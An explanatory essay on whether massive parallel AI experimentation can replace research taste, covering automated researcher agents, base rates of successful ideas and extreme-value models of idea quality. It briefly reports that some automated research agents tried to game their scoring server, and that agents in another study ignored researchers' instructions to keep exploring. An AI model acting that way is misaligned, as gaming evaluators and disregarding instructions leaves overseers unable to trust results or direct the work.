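# Can Massive Parallel Exploration Substitute for Research Taste?

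## What does it mean to replace research taste with breadth?

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. It matters because experiments take time and money. A laboratory that can run only ten experiments a year has to choose them from hundreds, and one that chooses well gets more out of its ten. Breadth is the number of different directions a group tries, as opposed to the effort it spends on each. Where AI makes experiments cheap enough to run thousands, a group might try many directions and keep whatever works, and choosing well would then matter less.

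Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the case for breadth in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). In the underlying study, nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on one problem in AI training, each costing about $22 per hour, and far outscored two human researchers who had spent a week on it. Anthropic concluded that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'". Many cheap experiments could find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would have found by choosing well, and could sometimes succeed in directions that researcher would have abandoned. The hard part of research would then shift from proposing promising ideas to evaluation, which means setting up experiments so that people can trust the results.

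In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues go a little further. They write that if taste means only picking the directions that end up with good results, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". Their example is a choice between estimating the probability that each training label is correct, which sounds elegant, and self-distillation, which simply trains a model on its own outputs but might still get better results.

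### How an AI agent runs an experiment

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model inside a loop. When the model writes a command, such as one to open a file or run a program, ordinary software executes it and returns the output to the model as more text. The model then uses that output to write its next command. The loop can go on for days without a person typing anything. Companies call agents that do research this way "AI scientists". Eliot Cowan, whose company built one named Carl, told Undark in *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) that Carl differs from a chatbot because his company designed it to generate ideas, test them and produce findings.

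Each of Anthropic's agents had an isolated workspace, a forum shared with the other agents, a store for code, and access to a remote server that scored its work. Suppose an agent suspects that some of the training examples are mislabeled and that the model would learn better without them. It writes code to drop those examples and starts a training run, which takes under two hours on models this small. It checks the log for errors, then sends the trained model's predictions to the server, which holds the correct answers out of the agent's reach and returns a single number. The agent posts its finding to the forum and moves on. A trial is one idea carried out and scored, and the evaluator is the procedure, usually a program, that scores it.

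Before the first trial, people picked the research problem, the models, the datasets and the score. Anthropic deliberately chose an outcome-gradable problem, one on which a program can score progress automatically and reliably. It concedes that most problems in alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend) are much less neat.

### The premises

The argument needs four things to be true at once.

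1. Trials are cheap. Cheap ideas are not enough, because someone or something still has to test them. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 American and British researchers. They said AI saved them about seven hours a week, yet nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. As Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the same study found that AI helped less in the laboratory.
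2. Good ideas are among those tried. A thousand trials can all be variations on five ideas. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas from AI agents with human papers from the same research areas, and the AI ideas lay closer together: their breadth, a measure of how far apart the ideas in an area are, was 7.5% lower.
3. Scores are cheap and trustworthy. If a person needs a day to check each result, ten thousand trials cost ten thousand days. If the agents can game the score, the checking is worth even more than the trials, and some of Anthropic's agents did try to game it.
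4. A winner on the test also wins where it matters. Anthropic's best method gave no statistically significant gain when the company tried it in the training of Claude Sonnet 4, a full-size commercial model.

Any one of the four can fail while the others hold, so the sections that follow test them separately.

### Four jobs that go by one name

People use "taste" to mean at least four things: choosing the problem, proposing ideas, deciding which ideas to test, and judging the results. Judging results falls outside the strict definition, which covers only judgments made before the results are in. But the same experienced people usually do all four, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI models' research taste, counts judging results as part of taste.

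The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *karpathy/autoresearch*, a program that lets an AI agent work overnight on speeding up the training of a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well the model predicts text that it did not train on. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and reverts it if not, then tries another. This makes about twelve trials an hour, or a hundred a night. Since every run lasts five minutes, a better score means that the model learned more in the same time.

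Breadth replaces taste most completely here in deciding which ideas to test. A researcher limited to three runs a day would have to rank the candidates, and would need a feel for whether a different learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large a step the model takes at each update) is more promising than a larger batch of data. With a hundred runs a night, the agent can test both and many more. It would have to rank candidates again if a run took a week, or if there were more candidates than runs.

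Breadth helps only partly with proposing ideas. A search can reach only the candidates in its search space, which depends on how its designers framed the problem. In this case the space contains every possible edit to the training code but excludes changes to the data, which the agent may not touch, so no number of trials would find a better dataset. Within that space, the agent's choices depend on its prior, which is whatever makes it favour some candidates before any trial. A language model gets its prior from the human writing it trained on. The prior affects the base rate, the share of trials that succeed under a stated definition of success. If two edits in a hundred improve the score, the base rate is 2%. More trials can make up for a low base rate, but not for a prior that never leads the search to the good idea.

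The evaluator does most of the judging in this loop, but two problems remain. First, training starts from random numbers, so two runs of identical code give slightly different scores, and the best of a hundred results usually owes some of its lead to luck. Statisticians call this tendency to overestimate the best of many noisy results the winner's curse. Second, an edit that helps for five minutes may not help over a month of training. Predictive validity, the correlation between a test's score and the outcome one cares about, measures how well the short test predicts the long run, and someone has to check it because the loop does not.

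Breadth does almost nothing to help choose a problem. Karpathy decided that a small model's training speed was worth a night of computing, and he chose the number to measure it by. If he had started a hundred loops on a hundred problems, he would have needed a score that could compare, for example, a faster model with a more truthful one, and nobody has a program that computes such a score.

The example also shows that a broad search still involves choices about where to go next. Researchers often picture a search problem as a fitness landscape, in which similar candidates lie close together and height represents score. A loop that keeps only improvements climbs until it reaches a local optimum, a candidate that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere. Evolutionary search tries to avoid this by varying several of the better candidates found so far, scoring the variants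 and repeating. Whichever method it uses, the loop must also decide how to divide its hundred runs, for example by giving sixty to the model's architecture and forty to the learning rate. This is a bandit problem, in which a searcher must divide trials among options and can learn how well each one works only by trying it.

Karpathy's experience fits this division of labour. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he had spent months tuning a training setup by hand, and in one night the agent found adjustments that he had missed. He now advises researchers to remove themselves from the loop wherever an objective metric exists. He is much less hopeful about work that is harder to measure: "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse."

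Tests of AI models suggest that choosing a research question and designing a way to answer it are separate skills, but the results conflict on which one the models are worse at. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 models propose studies of American politics. In a blind comparison with condensed papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, graders preferred the research designs of almost every leading model released since January 2026, but they mostly found the models' questions less valuable. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave agents a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the field published in 2026. By contrast, these agents found the directions that the field went on to take but fell short on the concrete approaches.

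Both measures have flaws. *IdeaTaste* rewards agreement with what researchers did next, which may not be what they should have done. The human graders in the politics study disagreed with one another about which questions were good, so the low marks for questions are hard to interpret.

### An older form of the argument

The idea that computation can stand in for human judgement is much older than AI agents. Its best-known statement is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, it argues that general methods that use ever cheaper computation far outperform methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with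 programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off.

This gives some support for breadth, but less than it first appears to. The rules of chess and Go determine who won, so researchers had an evaluator that was always correct without having to build one. People also chose which games to work on. And the essay is itself advice about which research directions to back, which is a matter of taste.

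In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that the scalable method is to try things and see what works. One condition for this is having a goal, he said, because without one a searcher cannot tell a better result from a worse one. He also called language models a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. If he is right, a team of language-model agents is a poor test of breadth without taste, because the agents start with a good deal of other people's taste.

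### Throughput is one factor of three

The opposing view is that research output depends on throughput (how many experiments a group runs, and how fast), how much the group learns from each experiment, and how well it chooses its experiments. Breadth directly improves only throughput. On this view, taste is a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. People acquire it one field at a time through practice, and a searcher without it learns very little from a lot of data. The essay *what if we make research compute-bound?* raises a similar concern about automated research, that a bad loop can use unlimited computing power on experiments that do not distinguish between rival explanations, and learn nothing.

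But if the three factors multiply, ten times the throughput makes up for choosing ten times worse, and the objection becomes a dispute about how much throughput it takes to offset poor taste. Searchers also acquire taste through trials, and agents can pool what they learn far more easily than people can, so breadth now might lead to better choices later.

Jaffe and Sherburn have measured one exchange rate between research taste and compute. On eight AI research tasks, the model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model and every human, does the programming. Each run gets 40 hours on a single H100 GPU. If the best human expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to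 4.37. Measured this way, taste is equivalent to a definite amount of computing time, and a searcher with less taste can catch up by running for longer.

The 2.3 refers to longer runs, and the runs in this test are serial, with one experiment after another. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that serial and parallel computing are not interchangeable. A longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, whereas a bigger cluster, which is mostly what breadth means, only allows more experiments in each round. So we can't read 2.3 as the number of extra agents that would close the gap, and the true number may well be higher. The tasks are also easy to verify and give quick feedback, which favours trials that use few resources.

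On open-ended questions, throughput may not be the limiting factor. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with hundreds of hours of computing, and asked the original authors to review the results. They rejected both. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, so these two reviews are weak evidence. The agents' logs are better evidence. In pilot runs the agents had settled on an approach too early, so the research team told them to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. According to the team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents ignored that instruction, dropped their most ambitious targets within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

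## How often do research ideas work?

The argument for trying many ideas depends on the base rate, the share of trials that succeed. If half of all ideas worked, a group could try four or five and hardly need to choose among ideas. If one in a thousand works, the group needs thousands of trials, or someone who can rule out most ideas beforehand. Base rates from different fields range from about 0.03% to 78%, largely because people define "idea" and "success" differently.

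### Websites, drugs and industrial products

Large technology firms have some of the best records of how often ideas work because they run so many A/B tests. In an A/B test, a firm shows the current version of a web page to one random group of visitors and a changed version to another, then compares what the two groups do. Microsoft runs 100,000 of these tests a year, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025).

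Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected success rates for ideas tested at several firms. A third succeeded at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% in Airbnb's search. An idea counts as a success if the firm believes it truly improved the measure used to judge its experiments. These are ballpark figures, since firms may count successes differently and nobody knows the true rates. Dmitriev (2016) reports that another third of the ideas at Microsoft made no detectable difference and the remaining third made things significantly worse, even though teams build features because they expect them to help.

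Drug development has a stricter standard for success. Companies drop most compounds in the laboratory, before any human trial. By the usual rough estimate, only about one in ten candidates that enter human trials wins approval. The cost per approved drug has risen for decades.

Stevens and Burley (1997) started at an earlier stage, with raw, unwritten ideas. In *3,000 Raw Ideas = 1 Commercial Success!*, they estimated that about 0.03% of such ideas succeed commercially. They based the estimate on several kinds of records and did not follow 3,000 particular ideas from start to finish.

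### Experiments that AI agents run

In March 2026, Karpathy let his AI agent run for two days. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that improved training, a success rate of 2.9%. The gains carried over to a larger, though still fairly small, model, which trained 11% faster with all 20 changes applied.

The same method had a far higher success rate when Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a variant of it to speed up Liquid, his company's software for building web pages from templates. Willison (2026) reports in *3 posts tagged “autoresearch”* that about 120 experiments led to 93 commits (saved changes to the code) and made the software 53% faster on its benchmarks. The success rate was roughly 78% if each commit represents one successful experiment. Many of the changes removed small amounts of wasted work, such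 as creating the same short text string hundreds of times, and a programmer can often spot such waste by reading the code.

Success rates fall when a system must produce research findings. *CodeScientist* (Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) combines ideas from published papers with ready-made pieces of code, then writes and runs its own experiments on AI agents. It generated about 2,000 ideas. An expert picked 50 that looked workable and different from one another, and added a few sentences of advice to each. The system attempted each idea five times, for 250 runs averaging $4.23 and a little over two hours each. Only 41% of the runs finished successfully.

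The system flagged 19 of the 50 ideas as having produced interesting results. Three outside researchers read the resulting papers, and a majority rated 13 as at least minimally sound and new. A member of the team then read the code, repeated the experiments with more samples and rejected seven of the 13. In three of the 19 cases, the effect vanished with more data. In another, the system reported that an agent did better by using a graph of its surroundings, but the agent never used the graph and picked its actions at random. That left six findings from the 50 ideas the expert had picked, or 12%, and the reviewers considered them incremental at best.

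The hardest set comes from mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who keeps a public catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 from 652 open problems as the most interesting and difficult. He included only problems whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The models had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Each model had one attempt per problem, limited to $300 of computing and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

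| Ideas | What counts as success | Trials | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to websites and online services | The firm believes the change truly improved its main measure | No counts by firm | 33% at Microsoft, 15% at Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, 8% in Airbnb search | Kohavi and colleagues |
| Drug candidates that enter human trials | Approval | Varies by estimate | About 10% | Usual rough estimate |
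| Raw industrial ideas | A commercially successful new product | Estimate, about 3,000 ideas per success | About 0.03% | Stevens and Burley |
| Changes to a small model's training code | Training improves | 700 | 2.9% (20) | Kahn |
| Changes to Shopify's Liquid | A saved change to the code | About 120 | About 78% (93) | Willison |
| CodeScientist's ideas, after an expert picked them | The finding passes outside review and a check of the code | 50 ideas, 250 runs | 12% of ideas (6) | Jansen and colleagues |
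| CodeScientist's ideas, with no human input | The finding passes an internal review | 100 ideas | 2% (2) | Jansen and colleagues |
| Open Erdős problems, one attempt each by GPT-6 Astra | A proof or disproof that passes the Lean check, for at most $300 | 68 | 2.9% (2) | Adamczewski and Bloom |

### Why equal rates can mean different things

Karpathy's agent and GPT-6 Astra have the same success rate, 2.9%, but their successes differ greatly. One of the agent's was a small adjustment that, together with 19 others, cut training time by about a tenth, while one of Astra's answered a question that mathematicians had left open for decades. The rate also depends on how success is defined. Jansen and colleagues could have reported 13 successes instead of six if they had stopped after the outside reviews.

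The rate also depends on how many ideas someone discarded before the first trial. CodeScientist's six findings are 12% of the 50 ideas tested but only 0.3% of the 2,000 it generated. The true rate for all 2,000 may be higher, since some of the 1,950 untested ideas might have worked. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that one of three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, scored above the acceptance threshold at a machine learning conference workshop. However, people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, and the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Selection can also push a rate down. Bloom chose his problems for their difficulty, so Astra would probably have solved a larger share of an unselected list.

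If an expert has already filtered the ideas, a high success rate partly reflects the expert's taste, so we can't use it to estimate how well a searcher would do without an expert.

Successes also differ widely in size. At Airbnb, 250 search experiments over a year and a half raised the share of visitors who booked by a total of 6%, and the average successful experiment added 0.3%. These figures fit the 8% success rate, which implies 20 successes. At Bing, too, the effect of a change rarely exceeds 0.3%. Yet one change there raised revenue by 12%, about as much as forty gains of 0.3%. It was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, and nobody had appreciated its value before the test. A low success rate is much easier to accept when one success can be that large, though some of the successes in any of these counts will be due to luck.

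### How many trials a base rate requires

Suppose each trial succeeds with probability p, and no trial affects another. One trial fails with probability 1 − p, so all of n trials fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, a group needs about 3/p trials. The exact numbers are 29 trials at a base rate of 10%, 99 at 3%, and 2,995 at 0.1%.

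If each trial costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost per success is c/p. The first price below is close to the cost of one CodeScientist run, the second is Epoch's budget for one Erdős problem, and the third represents a trial that requires a large training run or laboratory work.

| Base rate | Trials for a 95% chance | Average trials per success | Cost per success at $5 a trial | At $300 a trial | At $10,000 a trial |
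|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10 | $50 | $3,000 | $100,000 |
| 3% | 99 | 33 | $167 | $10,000 | $333,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | $5,000 | $300,000 | $10 million |

If one research idea in a thousand works, a small laboratory can afford to search for it at $5 a trial. At $10,000 a trial, each success would cost $10 million on average, and a researcher who could raise the success rate to 1% would save $9 million per success.

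The average number of trials per success can mislead a group that needs only one success. At a base rate of 3%, the average is about 33 trials, but a group that runs 33 still has a 37% chance of finding nothing. To be 95% sure of at least one success, it has to plan for about three times the average.

The base rates are also uncertain. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of an Erdős solution at roughly $10,000, which is $300 divided by a 3% success rate. But that rate is based on only 2 successes out of 68, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 10%. The cost per solution could therefore be anywhere from about $3,000 to $80,000. CodeScientist's 250 runs cost about $1,060, or $176 for each of the six findings, excluding the time of the expert who picked the ideas and of the people who checked the results.

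### The base rate depends on who proposes

The formula uses a fixed p, but a better proposer has a higher p. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude models designed small proteins to attach tightly to a given target protein, as many drugs do. Claude designed 30 proteins for each target, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested them. When the models worked on all their targets at once, 22.6% of Claude Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7% of Claude Mythos Preview's attached. Mythos Preview reached 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. The typical rate is 10 to 15%.

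At the typical rate, a laboratory would need to test 19 to 29 designs for a 95% chance that at least one works. At a rate of 35.1%, it would need to test seven. On one target, a small protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the designs entered in an earlier public competition.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Anthropic took the typical rate from a public database of designs for different targets, and easier targets would raise anyone's rate. Mythos Preview also had up to 2,500 GPU hours per target when it worked on one at a time, compared with up to 12,500 for 13 targets together, so part of the increase from 26.7% to 35.1% may come from the extra computing. Claude used that computing to generate candidates, improve them in simulation and screen out those that seemed unlikely to work. Some of the higher hit rate therefore comes from a broad, cheap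 computer search before the expensive laboratory test.

CodeScientist provides a cruder comparison. When an expert chose 50 ideas and commented on them, six (12%) led to findings that held up. In a pilot run of 100 ideas without human input, 2% did. When the team kept the expert's ideas but removed the comments, the system found four of the same six results, which suggests that the choice of ideas mattered more than the comments. The numbers are small, the system's results vary a lot between runs, and Jansen and colleagues say they cannot draw firm conclusions.

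### When ideas fail together

The formula holds only if trials are independent, meaning that a failure leaves the next trial's chances unchanged. Suppose a model solves 3% of the problems in a set. It might have a 3% chance on every problem, so that 99 attempts at any one of them would succeed at least once with 95% probability. Or it might always solve the same three problems in every hundred and never solve the rest, so that 99 attempts at a problem would be no better than one. A single pass through the set would give about the same score in both cases.

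Reality usually lies between these extremes, and the formula then overestimates the chance of success. Let P be the chance that an attempt solves a particular problem, and let p be the average of P over all problems. The chance of solving a randomly chosen problem within n attempts is 1 − E[(1 − P)^n], where E means the average over problems. Since (1 − P)^n curves upward as a function of P, its average is at least (1 − p)^n. The true chance is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, and it is lower whenever P varies and n > 1.

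Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Erdős test, made further attempts with Astra, many of them with larger budgets. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two out of four, and two more in one attempt out of three each. It made 172 attempts on 56 other problems and solved none. In total, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, or 7%. If every attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, 172 failures in a row would happen about twice in a million tries. Repetition helped with the problems that Astra solved only some of the time, but it was expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the five solutions took more than $220,000 of computing, an average of at least $44,000 each, which is over four times what the first pass suggested.

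The failures of Claude's protein designs also clustered by target. Across all 15 targets, 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) worked, but the rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little for another protein to hold, definitely attached. If each design had an independent 27% chance of working, the odds of that would be less than one in a trillion. A different model can sometimes succeed on a target where another fails. Opus 4.8 found several designs that attached to TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, while Mythos Preview, the stronger model overall, found none.

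The number of ideas can also greatly exaggerate the breadth of a search, because many of them may be nearly the same. Most of CodeScientist's 2,000 ideas were close copies or mechanical variations, such as applying a known method to another benchmark. Automatic filtering still left many duplicates, so people had to sort them by hand.

In an earlier test, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 127 runs on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with known answers. Most of the runs used models of GPT-5's generation. Together, the runs solved 57% of 290 problems, and Epoch estimated that the share solved would probably level off below 70% with more runs. Newer models have since passed 70%.

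Something similar happened with the Erdős problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 had been solved by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Other searchers therefore solved at least a dozen problems that Astra had failed to solve in Epoch's tests. Epoch's list doesn't count failed attempts, so we can't tell from it whether the later solutions came from more trials or from better ideas.

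## How many extra trials make up for weaker judgement?

A group that tries many ideas usually cares most about how good its best one is, which a base rate doesn't measure because it only divides ideas into successes and failures. In a simple model, each idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality, and research consists of drawing n ideas, testing them all and keeping the best. Better judgement improves the distribution and trying more ideas raises n, so we can work out how many extra draws make up for a worse distribution.

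Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, name four things that determine how good a group's chosen idea will be: the average quality of its ideas, their number, how much they vary in quality, and how well the group can tell good ideas from bad. The first calculations below leave out the fourth by assuming that a test reveals an idea's true quality.

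### When quality follows a bell curve

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which most ideas are close to average and very good ones are rare. The standard deviation measures how widely quality varies. About one idea in six is more than one standard deviation above average.

| Ideas tried | Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
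|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap between the best and worst of n draws, and the first two values are half that gap. For larger n, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)^4 for the expected best draw.

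Suppose two researchers' ideas vary equally, but one researcher's ideas are on average one standard deviation better. After 10 trials, the stronger researcher's best idea is on average 1 + 1.54 = 2.54 standard deviations above the weaker researcher's average. The weaker researcher needs about 110 trials to do as well, or 11 times as many. If the stronger researcher runs 100 trials, the weaker one needs about 2,600, or 26 times as many, and if the stronger one runs 1,000, the weaker one needs roughly 50,000, or about 50 times as many.

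The ratio of trials the weaker researcher needs to those the stronger one needs grows with the quality of the idea sought, because the weaker researcher's chance of having such an idea falls faster. If their averages differ by one standard deviation, an idea 1.5 standard deviations above the stronger researcher's average is 2.5 above the weaker one's. The stronger researcher has an idea at least that good about once in 15 trials, and the weaker one about once in 161, a ratio of 11. For an idea one standard deviation better, the odds are one in 161 and one in 4,300, a ratio of 27.

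If quality is normally distributed, cheap trials make good judgement more valuable when both researchers can use them. Extra trials make up for weaker judgement only if the weaker researcher gets far more of them than the stronger one. At $5 a trial, the weaker researcher's 2,600 trials cost $13,000 and the stronger researcher's 100 cost $500. The extra $12,500 may be worth paying if the stronger researcher is expensive or unavailable. At $10,000 a trial, the difference is $25 million.

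The number of extra trials needed depends heavily on the size of the gap in judgement. If the stronger researcher runs 100 trials, the weaker one needs about 4.5 times as many to make up for a gap of half a standard deviation, but only about twice as many for a gap of a quarter. So the rate at which trials make up for judgement isn't fixed here, whereas it would be if throughput and the choice of experiments simply multiplied.

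Variety can make up for a lower average. If the weaker researcher's ideas spread 40% more widely, the best of 100 is 1.4 × 2.51 = 3.51 standard deviations above that researcher's average, which equals the stronger researcher's 1 + 2.51. The extra bad ideas do little harm in this model because the group discards them.

Similar ideas have the opposite effect. Suppose half the variance in quality comes from something all the ideas share, such as a common approach that may or may not suit the problem. Drawing more ideas improves only the other half, so the expected best shrinks by a factor of √0.5, or about 0.71. A hundred such ideas are then worth about 16 independent ones, and a thousand about 56.

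### When a few ideas are worth far more than the rest

Research sometimes produces an idea ten times as good as a typical good one. A normal distribution almost never does, but a Pareto distribution allows for it. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where m is the lowest possible quality and a controls the tail, the part containing the rare, very good ideas. A smaller a means a heavier tail. An idea at least ten times as good as the minimum turns up about once in 316 draws if a is 2.5, and about once in 32 if a is 1.5.

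Suppose one researcher's ideas are c times as good as another's. Each of the stronger researcher's ideas then exceeds a high mark x with probability (cm/x)^a, which is c^a times the weaker researcher's probability of (m/x)^a. The weaker researcher therefore needs about c^a times as many trials to match the stronger one. That multiple is the same however many trials the stronger researcher runs. If the stronger researcher's ideas are twice as good, the weaker one needs about 2.1 times as many trials when a is 1.1, 5.7 times as many when a is 2.5, and 16 times as many when a is 4.

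This compares ratios, while the bell-curve calculation compared fixed differences. The table puts both on the same basis and adds the exponential distribution, whose tail is heavier than the normal distribution's but lighter than any Pareto distribution's.

| Trials by the stronger researcher | Weaker researcher's trials: normal, lead of one standard deviation | Exponential, same lead | Pareto with a = 2.5, same lead | Pareto with a = 2.5, ideas twice as good |
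|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 28 | 23 | 58 |
| 100 | 2,600 | 270 | 140 | 570 |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 2,700 | 1,200 | 5,700 |

If the quality of ideas has a heavy tail, a fixed lead in taste soon stops mattering as the number of trials grows. The best of 1,000 Pareto draws is about 16 standard deviations from zero, so a lead of one standard deviation adds little, and the weaker researcher needs only about 17% more trials to match it. Better taste still matters if it makes the biggest ideas proportionally bigger, but even then the weaker researcher can get the same result by running a fixed multiple of the trials.

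The number of extra trials the weaker researcher needs therefore depends on the shape of the tail. If the tail is thin, they need an idea of a quality they almost never produce. If it is heavy, most of the value comes from rare outliers that either researcher might find, and running more trials is a fairly efficient way to find them.

*Economies of Extremes* (De Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) applied the same mathematics to a venture-capital firm. With a Pareto-type tail, k times as many draws multiply the expected best by k^(1/a). The firm had evaluated about 700 proposals and invested in 35, but for lack of staff time it had turned away another 66 that looked interesting. The paper estimated a at about 2.5 from the money that 2,037 venture-backed American companies raised when they first sold shares to the public. With that value, evaluating 9% more proposals would raise the value of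 the firm's investments by about 3.5%. An average American fund would gain about $5.3 million for less than $500,000 of staff time. The estimate of a is only a rough guide, because companies that reach the stock market are a small and successful minority.

They also asked what would happen if the firm lowered its standards to evaluate 50% more proposals, and the extra ones contained outstanding deals only a quarter as often. The extra proposals would be equivalent to 12.5% more proposals of the usual quality, and the investments would still gain 4.8%. Even a large drop in quality can be worth accepting if the tail is heavy and evaluation is cheap.

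Website experiments also show heavy tails. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) found very heavy tails in experiments at Bing. They conclude that a firm with such heavy tails should try more ideas, even if each gets a smaller test, while a firm with thinner tails should run a few large experiments. According to *The inequality of A/B testing*, the best 2% of Bing's ideas produced 74.8% of the gains. If the gains followed a Pareto distribution exactly, the tail exponent a would be about 1.1, and making ideas twice as good would help only as much as running about 2.1 times as many trials.

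Other research problems can have thin tails, or none. De Treville and colleagues give the example of quality spread evenly between 0 and 1, where a searcher who has found an idea close to 1 has little reason to continue. The same is largely true of a benchmark with a maximum score of 100% once the best methods are close to it. The same set of ideas might therefore have a thin tail when measured by benchmark score and a heavy one when measured by eventual value. It is also hard to tell which kind of tail a field has, because there are few observations at the top. De Treville and colleagues cite a warning from work on patents that analysts often choose a distribution that fits most of the data well but underestimates the tail.

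The tail also affects how many more trials a group should run when trials get cheaper. *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing* (Dahan and Mendelson, 2001) models a firm that tests several product designs in parallel and keeps the most profitable. According to de Treville and colleagues, the best number of tests with a thin tail is b/c, where b measures the spread of profits and c is the cost of a test. The expected highest profit from n tests grows roughly as b ln n, so one more test adds about b/n, and testing stops being worthwhile when that falls to c. If tests become ten times cheaper, the firm should run ten times as many and spend the same total as before.

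With a Pareto-type tail, the best number of tests is proportional to (b/c)^(a/(a − 1)). If a is 2.5 and tests become ten times cheaper, the firm should run about 46 times as many and spend about 4.6 times as much in total. Cheap AI experiments would then justify increasing the number of tests much more than proportionally to the fall in price.

### Screening ideas before the test

A group often has more ideas than it can test, so someone has to predict which are best. Let r be the correlation between the predictions and the ideas' true quality, where 0 means the predictions are useless and 1 means they are perfect. If both are normally distributed, an idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above average has a true quality that is, on average, r × z standard deviations above average. The highest of n predictions is, on average, as many standard deviations above the mean as the highest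 of n true qualities, so the top-ranked idea is, on average, r times as far above the mean as the true best. With 100 ideas, the true best is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so if r is 0.3, the top-ranked idea averages 0.3 × 2.51 = 0.75 standard deviations above it.

A group can also combine the two methods by generating many ideas, ranking them and testing only the top few. The last column of this table shows the result when it generates 10,000 ideas and tests the 100 it ranks highest.

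| r | Average quality of the top-ranked of 100 ideas | Random ideas the group would have to test to do as well | Random tests that match 100 tests chosen from 10,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | Fewer than 2 | About 200 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 2 to 3 | About 900 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 6 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 100 | 10,000 |

Weak judgement is unreliable for picking a single winner but very useful for choosing which ideas to test. With an r of 0.3, screening makes each test worth about nine random ones. Taste and breadth can therefore complement each other, as long as generating ideas takes far fewer resources than testing them. Scannell and Bosley used similar reasoning in a model of drug discovery, where the predictions come from laboratory tests.

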